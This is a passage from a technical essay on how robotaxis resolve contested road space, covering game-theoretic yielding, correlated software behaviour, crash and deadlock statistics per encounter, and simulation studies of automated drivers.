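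1. The car and other road users keep wanting the same space, and whoever yields loses time.
2. The others learn that this car always yields.
3. Pushing in front of it therefore costs them nothing.
4. People take an advantage that costs them nothing.
5. So they push in every time, and in a busy place the car never gets anywhere. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.
6. If the car can only yield or drive on, it must sometimes drive on to make others wait, and in a small share of cases that will end in a collision.

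The first five steps are about lost time, which is different from failing to get through. If a human driver always pushes in front of a robotaxi and the robotaxi then follows within the time limit, every encounter counts as cooperative, yet the robotaxi could lose so much time that it is useless as a taxi at rush hour. When two robotaxis both always yield, neither exploits the other, but they deadlock because neither moves.

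*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) is the best-known version of the same argument, applied to pedestrians. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when pedestrians have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision. If a self-driving car reliably stops, pedestrians can cross whenever it has room to brake. He expects this to slow self-driving cars in dense city centres. He also suggests that self-driving cars might cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake.

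The pedestrian case doesn't transfer neatly to two cars. A pedestrian risks far more harm than a car's passengers do, whereas two robotaxis risk roughly the same. The pedestrian case also assumes that people know which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. That assumption was more doubtful when most self-driving cars were still prototypes. People and other robotaxis' cameras can now easily recognise a Waymo with a sensor dome on its roof.

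Bitar, Watling and Romano (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Spatial Parameters in Modelling the Evolutionary Interaction*, simulated populations in which human drivers force priority over automated cars. The automated cars did best when they started in a few large clusters and travelled only short distances, so that they mostly met each other. But the researchers built the human drivers' behaviour into the payoffs, so their result can't show how often drivers force priority. They also assumed that automated cars deal with each other efficiently, which still needs to be measured.

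**Right of way.** A large enough fine for pushing in makes step 3 false. Against a car that always yields, going scores 1 and yielding scores −1, so an expected fine of more than 2 would make going the worse choice. If the police catch 1 offender in 50, the fine has to be more than 100. In one future that Millard-Ball considers, as described in Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians would face traffic tickets and most of the liability for accidents. Robotaxi companies have another reason to obey right-of-way rules, because they need a regulator's permission to operate.

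The law doesn't help a car that never uses its right of way, though. If the other car obeys the law and waits too, neither moves. A developer who makes the car yield whenever there is doubt therefore risks replacing exploitation with deadlock.

**Taking space without planning a crash.** A car can often claim a gap while the other still has plenty of room to stop, whereas Step 6 treats driving on as risking a collision. Camara and Fox calculate stopping distance as the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance, or *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *μ* the grip of the tyres and *g* gravity. At 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and *μ* = 0.7, a car needs about 4.3 metres to stop. If one car enters the gap when the other is 15 metres away, the second can stop with more than ten metres to spare.

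The first car relies on the second to brake, and brakes and sensors can fail, so some risk of contact remains. But nobody has to program the first car to accept a crash for the sake of its reputation. If the second car keeps coming, the first can still stop. It will then be standing in the gap, so the second gains nothing by pushing on.

Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical and suggest smaller, more frequent penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or driving close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. They warn that it is unclear whether deliberately inflicting even minor harm on the public is legal. Most of these penalties would not deter another robotaxi. A horn, for example, would affect its driving only if its developers had programmed it to avoid being honked at.

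A robotaxi that pushes in is easier to trace than a pedestrian who steps out and disappears into a crowd, because it has a number plate and an owner, and the other car has filmed it. Pedestrians are not always anonymous, though, as Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen has tried to fine jaywalkers by face recognition. Two fleets in one city also meet repeatedly, so a company whose cars keep pushing in can expect complaints or the same treatment in return. But pushing in may gain a car only two seconds each time, and a rival would have to compare thousands of encounters to prove a pattern.

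The strict conclusion that developers must build in some chance of a crash therefore depends on a model without laws, lasting records or any way to occupy space safely. The claim that people may take advantage of cars that always stop is more robust. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video study and a modelling study that all suggest it. For two robotaxis, however, the more useful lesson is that each should go when the convention gives it the turn.

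### What drivers did when a crash was no longer likely

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) staged a game of chicken with small robot cars. They recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs, and each person steered a car remotely using its onboard camera. The two cars drove towards each other on a single-lane track. A player could leave the track to let the other car through, but this cut their own car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds. A player could earn up to $1.50 a round, with less for a slower trip and nothing after 30 seconds.

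The main experiment had 240 players. Some drove with no assistance. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment, or both. Half the pairs in each group could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" This made eight combinations of 15 pairs each.

The pairs played repeatedly, so they could have earned more by taking turns giving way than by both always swerving. Few pairs discovered this without messages. The table gives percentages of rounds.

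| Assistance | One car gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of players with neither automatic assistance nor messages crashed in 10.7% of rounds. Automatic steering reduced crashes, but players almost stopped giving way. They could drive straight ahead and rely on the system to swerve, which left them no worse off than steering aside themselves, so both cars usually ended up off the track and lost time. Automatic braking left players to decide whether to give way, and more of them did.

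These results support one part of the threat argument, that people yield less when they lose little by not yielding. But the group with both systems suggests that the loss need not be a crash. Their cars first stopped, then slowed and swerved if the players kept going, which made driving straight ahead slower than giving way. Without messages, these players behaved much like those with braking alone. The lost time restored much of the yielding that automatic steering had removed, but it did not restore turn-taking, which stayed at 5.3% even with messages.

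In another experiment, 60 people played half the rounds with automatic steering and half without it. Shirado and colleagues report that people still reciprocated less after the system was switched off.

The groups were small. Fifteen pairs each played ten rounds, so the 5.3% for unassisted turn-taking represents only eight of 150 rounds, and rounds played by the same pair aren't independent. The experiment also used model cars driven by people, whereas a robotaxi has no sense of fairness to lose when a safety system is added. If two fleets are to take turns, their developers will have to program or train that behaviour, and the experiment gives them a reason to retest it whenever they add a system that makes contact less likely.

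### Two copies of one program

The mixed-equilibrium calculation assumed that the two cars randomize independently. This is doubtful when they run identical software, because two copies in mirrored positions receive similar images and so tend to make the same choice.

If *ρ* is the correlation between the two choices, the probability that both go becomes *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Even a small correlation matters, because *p*² is so small. The next table keeps *p* at 2/1002.

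| Correlation | Both go | One goes | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 in a million | 0.40% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 203 in a million | 0.36% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 1,996 in a million | 0% | 99.8% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two cars' choices makes it about 50 times as likely that both go as it would be if they chose independently. With perfect correlation, they never cooperate, however long they keep trying. Even software that chooses at random could be perfectly correlated if both copies start their random-number generators from the same value, such as the time of day. Starting each generator from the car's serial number would fix that particular fault.

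A rule based on a visible difference between the cars can make their actions negatively correlated. If both cars run the same software and follow the rule "the car nearer to a passing place pulls in", one pulls in and the other continues, provided that both estimate the distances the same way.

### When others know how the car drives

Developers often improve driving software by trying something and keeping what works. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) explains how this can mislead. In its example, a car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The careful days bring fewer crashes but some delay, so the company makes the whole fleet careful. Other drivers then learn to expect careful cars and start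 cutting in. Trips take longer than they did on the trial's careful days, and some of the safety gain disappears.

The trial measured the effect of a careful *act* while the car's *policy*, its overall pattern of choices, was a mixture. Bell and colleagues study environments in which the result depends on both. These are called "Newcomblike" after Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects you to choose. They use a version of this problem as a simple model of the careful car. The scores below are theirs, and the driving labels follow their comparison.

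| | Others expect a firm car | Others expect a timid car |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts firmly** | 10 | 0 |
| **Acts timidly** | 15 | 5 |

Acting timidly scores 5 more than acting firmly, whatever the other cars expect. But those expectations depend on the car's policy, so a car that is always firm scores 10, while one that is always timid scores 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that a common kind of learning program can't settle on the better policy here. The program estimates how well each action turns out and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. If it settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that its actions score best given that the policy is in use. The only ratifiable policy in this table is to be timid every time.

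A similar gap appears when two copies play the game of chicken from the start of this section. If each goes with probability *p*, its average score is −1002*p*² + 3*p* − 1, which is highest when *p* is about 0.0015. But at that value, going scores about −0.5 and yielding about −1, so a program that treats the other car's behaviour as fixed learns to go more often. The two scores are equal only when *p* is about 0.002, where both copies go, and crash, in about 4 encounters in a million instead of 2.2. The average score is only slightly lower, but the crash rate is 78% higher than if the developer had chosen one policy for both cars.

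Some learning programs never settle on a fixed policy. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the best policy is an even mixture of two actions, but a program that nearly always picks the action that currently looks best can't keep to that mixture. The same problem arises when a program plays chicken against a copy of itself. When both copies mostly yield, going looks better, so they shift towards going until yielding looks better again. Test results could then depend on when the developer stopped the training.

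Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly like this, because most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions, not its policy. In some games the learning programs reach the best policy. The strength of the effect when two robotaxis meet depends on how each learns about the other. A human driver may change habits after a few encounters with timid cars, but a rival's robotaxi may not change until its developers retrain it on recent traffic. Thousands of cars could then change on the same night. Encounters counted before such an update involved a pairing of policies that is no longer on the road.

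When two cars from the same fleet meet, a fleet-wide update changes how both behave. If a company puts a new version in 10% of its cars and they mix freely with the rest, about 81% of encounters within the fleet will be between two old versions, 18% will be mixed, and 1% will be between two new ones. A trial with 10,000 such encounters would include about 100 between two new versions, but after a full release all encounters within the fleet will be of that kind. Putting the test cars in one district would raise that number, although drivers there would also learn how the new version behaves sooner than drivers elsewhere.

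## Probability per encounter and the amount of data it takes

A trial that yields 100 encounters between two new software versions will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 encounters. The number of encounters needed depends on which probability the analyst wants to estimate and how small it is.

### Per mile, per encounter, per kind of encounter

The probability of a crash is undefined until its unit is given, such as per mile or per encounter. A rate per mile depends on both how often automated cars meet and how well they handle each encounter. In the invented example below, a company adds cars in one city, while the chance that an encounter between two of them ends in contact stays at 1 in 10,000.

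| Cars | Miles a year | Miles a car drives per meeting | Encounters | Collisions | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 million | 400 | 62,500 | about 6 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 200 | 250,000 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 200 million | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

The rate per mile quadruples, and would fall again if the company spread the same cars over four cities, even though the software stays the same. Real fleets are growing fast enough for this to matter. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts Waymo's driverless total at 127 million miles in September 2025. That total had more than doubled by the following June.

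Even the direction of a trend can depend on the denominator. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the monthly count of incidents involving autonomous vehicles rises very slightly over the years, while the number per million test miles in California falls. These trends provide little evidence about safety, because neither is statistically distinguishable from no change, and the counts cover 2014 to 2025 while the mileage covers only 2020 to 2024.

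A collision between two cars from the same fleet can be counted once or twice. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. Waymo publishes crashed vehicles per mile, which suits comparisons with human drivers but counts a collision between two Waymos twice. A probability per encounter should count it once. Waymo also points out that injured people per mile will appear to fall as a fleet grows, because more of its cars end up in the same crash. Fleet growth alone can therefore raise or lower a per-mile figure.

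Dividing by the number of encounters removes the effect of fleet size but not of where the cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pairing deadlocks in 1 of 500 encounters on one-lane streets and in 1 of 20,000 at four-way stops. In an old district where 10% of encounters happen on one-lane streets, the average is about 1 in 4,100. In a suburb where only 1% do, it is about 1 in 14,400. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the same problem with mileage, since a car tested on easy roads with little traffic could have a spotless record and still be unsafe in real congestion.

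To be usable, a probability has to be for a specific outcome, setting and pair of software releases, for example the chance of a deadlock at the 30-second limit per daytime encounter between one Waymo release and one Zoox release on a one-lane street. Each added condition makes the probability more useful but leaves fewer encounters from which to estimate it.

### How often two automated cars meet

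If a share *q* of the traffic is automated and the cars mix at random, both cars are automated in *q*² of two-car encounters. At a 1% share, that is 1 encounter in 10,000. Another 1.98% of encounters involve one automated car and one human driver, which makes them about 200 times as common as encounters between two automated cars.

Robotaxis don't mix at random, though. They share depots and chargers, and they queue at airport pickup zones and outside stadiums. Their routing software may also send them down the same few streets, because it uses similar maps and avoids the same difficult left turns. This clustering makes them meet more often, because the average of *q*² over a city equals the square of the average *q* plus the variance of *q* from place to place. If automated cars make up 1% of traffic overall but all of them drive on streets that carry a tenth of it, their share there is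 10%. Both cars are then automated in 1% of encounters on those streets and in 0.1% across the city, which is ten times the 0.01% expected from random mixing.

The extra meetings also tend to be slow and on ground that the company has mapped carefully, as when two Waymos edge past each other at a depot gate. If thousands of these encounters are counted together with a few dozen on steep one-lane streets, the average will mostly reflect the depot encounters.

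An outsider could roughly estimate Waymo's local share of traffic from a file the company offers. The file gives Waymo's miles and human-driven miles for each small square of the map. But the human mileage is an annual average, so the estimate would miss the hour after a concert when the share is highest. The file also doesn't cover Tesla or Zoox.

### Ten pairings, and then an update

A city with *k* companies has *k*(*k* + 1)/2 pairings, including a company's cars meeting each other. Four companies give ten pairings, six of them between different companies. If each company runs two software versions at the same time, there are eight systems and 36 pairings.

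When one of the four companies replaces its software, four of the ten pairings change, the one between its own cars and the three with its rivals' cars. If every company released new software every eight weeks on its own schedule, a pairing between two rivals would last four weeks on average before one side changed. On a strict view, the count of encounters for that pairing then goes back to zero. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* takes this view of mileage, because nobody can know whether a code change has introduced a new failure. *Certified Control* (2021) also holds that a code change invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving.

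Most software updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, and discarding all data from earlier versions would leave little useful road data, so analysts usually give the old data some weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) does this for insurance rates, where an insurer must set a price for cars whose risk can jump with any release. It uses data on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, but dividing them by city, software version and quarter leaves few crashes in each group.

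Jang builds on a classical actuarial formula, in which the estimate for one city is *Z* times the city's own rate plus (1 − *Z*) times the group average, with *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*). Here *w* is the amount of driving in that city, and *K* is large when chance variation within a city is large compared with true differences between cities. The Waymo cities got weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so each city's own record counted for less than half of its estimate. The same formula could be applied to software releases. In an invented example, a new version deadlocks 3 times in 10,000 encounters, while its predecessors averaged 1 per 10,000. If the new version's weight were 0.3, its estimated rate would be 1.6 per 10,000.

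This kind of averaging works if the new release resembles the old ones, but it is misleading when the new release is much worse, which is the case that worries a regulator. The assumption that releases are similar is even weaker when two cars from the same fleet meet, because a new release changes both at once. Waymo mostly doesn't divide its published record by release, arguing that smaller portions have less statistical power, and relies on a separate internal review to approve each new version. Combining releases is reasonable for a long-run comparison with human drivers, but it can't show whether last month's release gets stuck more often than the one before.

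### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each encounter has the same probability *p* of ending in a deadlock, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the *p* at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true probability were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* encounters would be less than one in twenty.

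Bounding the deadlock probability at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a deadlock, and bounding the collision probability at 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million without a collision. One event raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. If an analyst sees one deadlock in the first 30,000 encounters, the same bound takes about 47,000 encounters in total.

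A count of zero crashes can mean little when mileage is low. Waymo, for example, lists no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers in each city. The table applies the rule of three to the mileage in those cities.

| City | Waymo miles to June 2026 | Upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
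| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that Waymo does better than human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo's true rate could still be higher than the human one, because average drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance and could easily have had none.

### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) is the best-known use of this calculation for cars. It estimates how far automated cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

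| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second is much larger because a precise estimate requires observing deaths. A 20% margin requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row shows the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, a 50% chance would require 5 billion miles.

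Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers can't prove safety by driving alone. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, had made the argument in aerospace more than twenty years earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) regretted that Kalra and Paddock cited neither work, though he thinks their calculation still holds.

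Another participant, Derek Jones, asked why the fleet had only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Real fleets are between these two sizes. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, 275 million miles take about 16 months and 8.8 billion take 42 years. Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but those miles were spread over many software releases, and it says it still hasn't driven enough to test its rate of fatal crashes separately.

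Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked a different question, whether anyone can show that a car is safe enough *before* it goes into mass use. Assessing a fleet that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles is easier. Both questions apply to robotaxi encounters, because Waymos have been meeting each other for years, while a company that enters a city tomorrow creates pairings with no record.

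Strigini also notes that the RAND calculation treats the car and its use as unchanging and ignores everything known about the car except its mileage, though nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore combines the driving record with earlier evidence, such as checks of the design. The drawback is that the final confidence depends heavily on the confidence at the start. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for limiting risk while a company expands in steps, each justified by the record so far.

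### From miles to encounters

If each Waymo met another one every 100 miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce 2.71 million logged meetings. Each encounter would appear in two cars' logs, so there would be about 1.36 million encounters. If none ended in contact, the upper bound on the probability of a collision per encounter would be 3/1,360,000, or about 2 in a million.

The encounter rate here is a guess, and the bound moves in proportion to it.

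| Assumed miles per meeting | Encounters | Bound on collision if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.6 million | 0.2 in a million |
| 100 | 1.36 million | 2.2 in a million |
| 1,000 | 136,000 | 22 in a million |

Zero collisions is also an assumption. Two Waymos appear to have hit each other in the North Beach standoff of December 2025. If that was the only such case, the figure in the middle row would become 3.5 in a million.

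If each Waymo meets another once per 100 miles, the fleet must drive 6 million miles to have 30,000 encounters, since each involves two cars. The fleet covers that distance in about ten days. The main obstacle to bounding the deadlock rate at 1 in 10,000 would then be that no public source records deadlocks. Bounding the collision rate at 1 in 10 million would take the same fleet 6 billion miles, or about 29 years. Because driving alone would take so long, researchers also use *importance sampling* (simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and reweighting the results) and *surrogate measures* such as near misses.

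There is much less data on encounters between rival companies' cars, because the smaller fleet limits how many occur. Tesla's cars had driven about 3.6 million driverless miles by late October 2026. If they had met a Waymo every 100 miles, there would have been 36,000 such encounters. This count isn't halved, as it is for encounters within one fleet, because only one car in each encounter is a Tesla. If none of those encounters had ended in deadlock or collision, the upper bound on the probability of each would be about 1 in 12,000 per encounter. That bound is tight enough to be useful for deadlock, but far too loose for collision. Splitting the data by street type and software release would soon make the deadlock bound too loose as well.

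### One count for all three outcomes

Companies and researchers could estimate each outcome from whatever source is handy, say deadlocks from complaints and collisions from crash reports. The results would have different denominators and needn't add up to anything sensible. It is better to sort one set of encounters into outcomes and estimate all the probabilities together. If cooperation, deadlock and collision have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, which sum to 1, the chance of seeing them *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ times in *n* independent encounters is

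*n*!/(*x*₁! *x*₂! *x*₃!) × *p*₁^*x*₁ × *p*₂^*x*₂ × *p*₃^*x*₃

The counts of each outcome follow a *multinomial distribution*, and the best estimate of an outcome's probability is its share of all encounters. Here is an invented record of 40,000 encounters for one pairing.

| Outcome | Count | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 39,988 | 99.97% | 99.94% to 99.99% |
| Deadlock | 12 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 1.3 to 5.8 in 10,000 |
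| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 in 10,000 |

Each interval has 98.3% confidence, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 5%. This is one reason the collision bound is looser than the 0.75 in 10,000 that the rule of three would give. Livelocks and encounters that a person resolved would get separate rows.

An analyst who wants a single estimate of the collision probability, rather than a bound, has to add an assumption to the data. One old method adds one imaginary encounter of each outcome to the count. Here it gives 1 in 40,003, which is above zero only because of the imaginary collision.

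The joint count matters most when software changes. Suppose an update makes the cars more assertive, and the next 40,000 encounters contain 2 deadlocks and 3 collisions. Total failures have dropped from 12, all of them deadlocks, to 5. The fall in deadlocks is statistically significant, because a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 in the update's favour would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise in collisions isn't, because if each of the three collisions were equally likely to fall in either period, all three would fall in the second period one time in eight. A company that followed the usual practice of reporting only significant results would therefore announce fewer deadlocks and leave out the collisions. Publishing all the counts prevents this omission.

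### Encounters that are not independent

Robotaxi encounters are not independent of one another, although everything so far has treated them as if they were. The same two programs meet at the same junction every evening, and if a hedge blocks both cars' view, they may deadlock there repeatedly. Ten deadlocks at that junction give an analyst less information about the city than ten in different places.

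When there are some events to count, a simple correction is to divide the number of encounters by a clustering factor. This factor is the sum of the squared deadlock counts at each location, divided by the total number of deadlocks. If the 12 deadlocks above happened at 12 different places, the factor is 12/12 = 1 and nothing changes. If nine happened on one street and the other three at three different places, it is (81 + 1 + 1 + 1)/12 = 7. The 40,000 encounters are then worth only about 5,700 independent ones, and the interval becomes roughly 2.6 times as wide. The correction is shaky when one street dominates the total, so a sensible analyst would report that street separately.

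If a record contains no deadlocks, an analyst can still adjust for clustering with the textbook formula, which divides the number of encounters, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Here *m* is the number of encounters per location and *r* measures how alike encounters at one location are, from 0 to 1. If 30,000 encounters without a deadlock are spread evenly over 300 locations and *r* is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. The effective sample is then about 5,000, and the upper bound on the deadlock probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If *r* were 1, so that each location either always caused a deadlock or never did, the effective sample would be 300 and the bound would be 1 in 100. Because *r* can't be estimated from a record without deadlocks, the analyst would have to estimate it from something more common, such as waits of over ten seconds.

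Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a run of the software fails with probability *λ* if the previous run failed and *x* otherwise. If *λ* is larger than *x*, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − *λ*). A clean record limits how often bursts are likely to start, but each burst can contain several failures, so the rule of three becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *λ*)). For the same bound, the analyst needs twice as many clean encounters with *λ* = 0.5 and ten times as many with *λ* = 0.9.

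The analyst doesn't know *λ* either. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor's starting beliefs would justify, and find that if those beliefs include some chance that failures cluster, a long enough run with no failures eventually *lowers* that confidence. The run may be clean because the software is good, or because the tests were unusually easy or nobody noticed the failures. In their example of an automated car, a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none. In the model, a failure followed by a success rules out the worst possibility, that once the software starts failing it never stops. These are worst-case figures, and a company with detailed logs could remove some of the doubt by checking that its detector works and that the encounters were ordinary.

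Cars on the same software release all run the same code, so extra encounters reveal little about a fault that appears only in conditions the fleet hasn't met, and no formula corrects for this. Waymo notes that the cities in its record get no appreciable snowfall. Even 1.36 million clean encounters on dry or rainy streets would therefore be little help in predicting what two Waymos will do when they meet on a narrow hill in the snow.

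## Simulating encounters between automated drivers

A simulator can produce encounters far faster than a fleet can. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses one that computes 390,000 steps a second on a single consumer graphics card. Each step moves one car forward by a tenth of a second, so a 30-second encounter between two cars takes 600 steps. At that speed, simulating the 30,000 deadlock-free encounters that would bound a deadlock rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 46 seconds. Simulating the 30 million collision-free encounters that would bound a collision rate at 1 in 10 million takes about 13 hours.

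So the number of encounters stops being the obstacle, and the main question becomes how closely the simulated drivers match real ones.

### One encounter, step by step

In a *closed-loop* simulation, each car's movement changes what the others observe next. Two cars on the narrow street would go through these steps:

1. The researcher draws the lanes and kerbs as lines, puts a car at each end with a starting speed, and gives each car a goal beyond the far end.
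2. The simulator gives each driving program its own view of the scene. This typically covers the road and the other vehicles within 50 metres, with their positions, headings and speeds, but not their goals.
3. Each program returns an action, usually an acceleration and a steering angle.
4. The simulator moves every car forward by a tenth of a second and checks whether any outlines overlap. A car at 5 metres per second advances half a metre.
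5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until both cars reach their goals or the time limit passes. The researcher then sorts the recording into an outcome.

The researcher repeats the run under many conditions to estimate a probability, and the choice of conditions matters as much as the driving programs do. If the two cars arrive within half a second of each other in every run, the simulation will contain far more ties than a real street does.

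Many studies take the conditions they simulate from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each simulated car starts where a recorded car started, and its goal is the place where that car ended up.

### Replayed cars can't give way

In many tests, the software drives only one car, and the others replay paths recorded from human drivers, whatever the tested car does. Suppose a southbound car in the recording waited four seconds for another driver and then set off. If the software takes that driver's place and waits too, the southbound car still sets off after four seconds and may hit the tested car. Replay also can't produce a deadlock, because the replayed car never waits for the tested one.

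Cornelisse and colleagues therefore keep a separate count of the contacts that the tested car caused. A car driven by one of their policies touched another road user in 2.0% of replay runs but was at fault in only 0.7%. About two-thirds of its contacts were not its fault under their rules, for example because a replayed car hit it from behind.

Other tests use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. An IDM car reacts to the vehicle ahead, but it only follows its lane and keeps its distance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows that such traffic is easy to handle. On a widely used benchmark, a simple planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions beat leading learned planners, so a high score there is weak evidence that a car can settle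 who goes first.

A simulation can count how often cars cooperate, deadlock or collide only if every car in the encounter responds to the others. The results then depend heavily on the kind of program driving the cars.

### Cars that share a protocol

One approach is to give every car the same rules and try to prove that they work. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) does this for cars on a grid of squares. In each time step, cars move in order from front to back, so each one knows what the car ahead has done. If two cars want the same space during a lane change, the one that has gone longest without making progress gets it, and ID numbers break ties.

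Every car also keeps a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. A car may take an action only if every car's backup plan, including its own, remains safe afterwards. The proof that cars never collide relies on this rule. If all cars can stop safely now, they will take only actions that leave all of them able to stop safely at the next step, and so on.

The cars could satisfy that rule by never moving, so Cai and colleagues also prove that every car eventually arrives. This proof holds only in sparse traffic. Cars driving round a block can fill the whole loop, and then none can move because each is waiting for the square ahead. To exclude this, the total number of cars must be below *M* − 1, where *M* is the number of squares in the smallest loop, not counting intersections. If that loop has 40 squares, the proof covers at most 38 cars in the entire city. The condition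 is deliberately strict because it allows for the worst possible placement of the cars.

Cai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations of 250 time steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the condition allows. They saw no collisions and no deadlocks. On average, 77% of cars reached their destinations on the straight road, 36% on the small city grid and 43% on the large one. New cars kept entering during each run, so many of the rest may have run out of time. By the rule of three, after 100 runs without a deadlock on one map, deadlocks could still occur in up to about 3% of runs.

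The guarantees depend on error-free messages between cars, traffic lights at every intersection and every car using the protocol. An older study, *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008), shows what can happen when one car fails. It simulates a junction divided into tiles, where a computer takes bookings for each tile. Each approaching car asks for the tiles it will need and the times it will need them. If another car has already booked any of them for those times, the computer refuses and the car has to ask again. A lost message therefore delays a car but doesn't cause a crash.

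The system is efficient because cars pass close to each other. They ignore other vehicles inside the junction because a planned near miss would look like an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone made one car stop instantly at a random point and watched for 60 seconds. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped and stayed there. The table shows the average number of crashed cars, including the car they stopped.

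| Junction | No safety measures | Bookings stop, no car gets the alarm | Bookings stop, every car gets the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lanes, all automated | 27.9 | 2.63 | 1.36 |
| 6 lanes, all automated | 90.9 | 3.23 | 1.77 |
| 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 19.3 | 2.23 | 1.22 |
| 6 lanes, 5% human drivers | 49.3 | 2.35 | 1.50 |

Most of the improvement came from refusing new bookings after the first crash. The runs with human drivers had only a third of the traffic, so we can't conclude that a few human drivers improve safety, even though those runs look safer.

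These are averages per breakdown, so calculating a probability per crossing would also require knowing how often cars break down. Dresner and Stone used a report that blamed over 95% of accidents on driver error to estimate roughly that their system would cut collisions at intersections by more than 80%. That estimate assumes that automated drivers make no errors, which the robotaxi incidents of 2025 and 2026 contradict.

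### Cars that reason one step further

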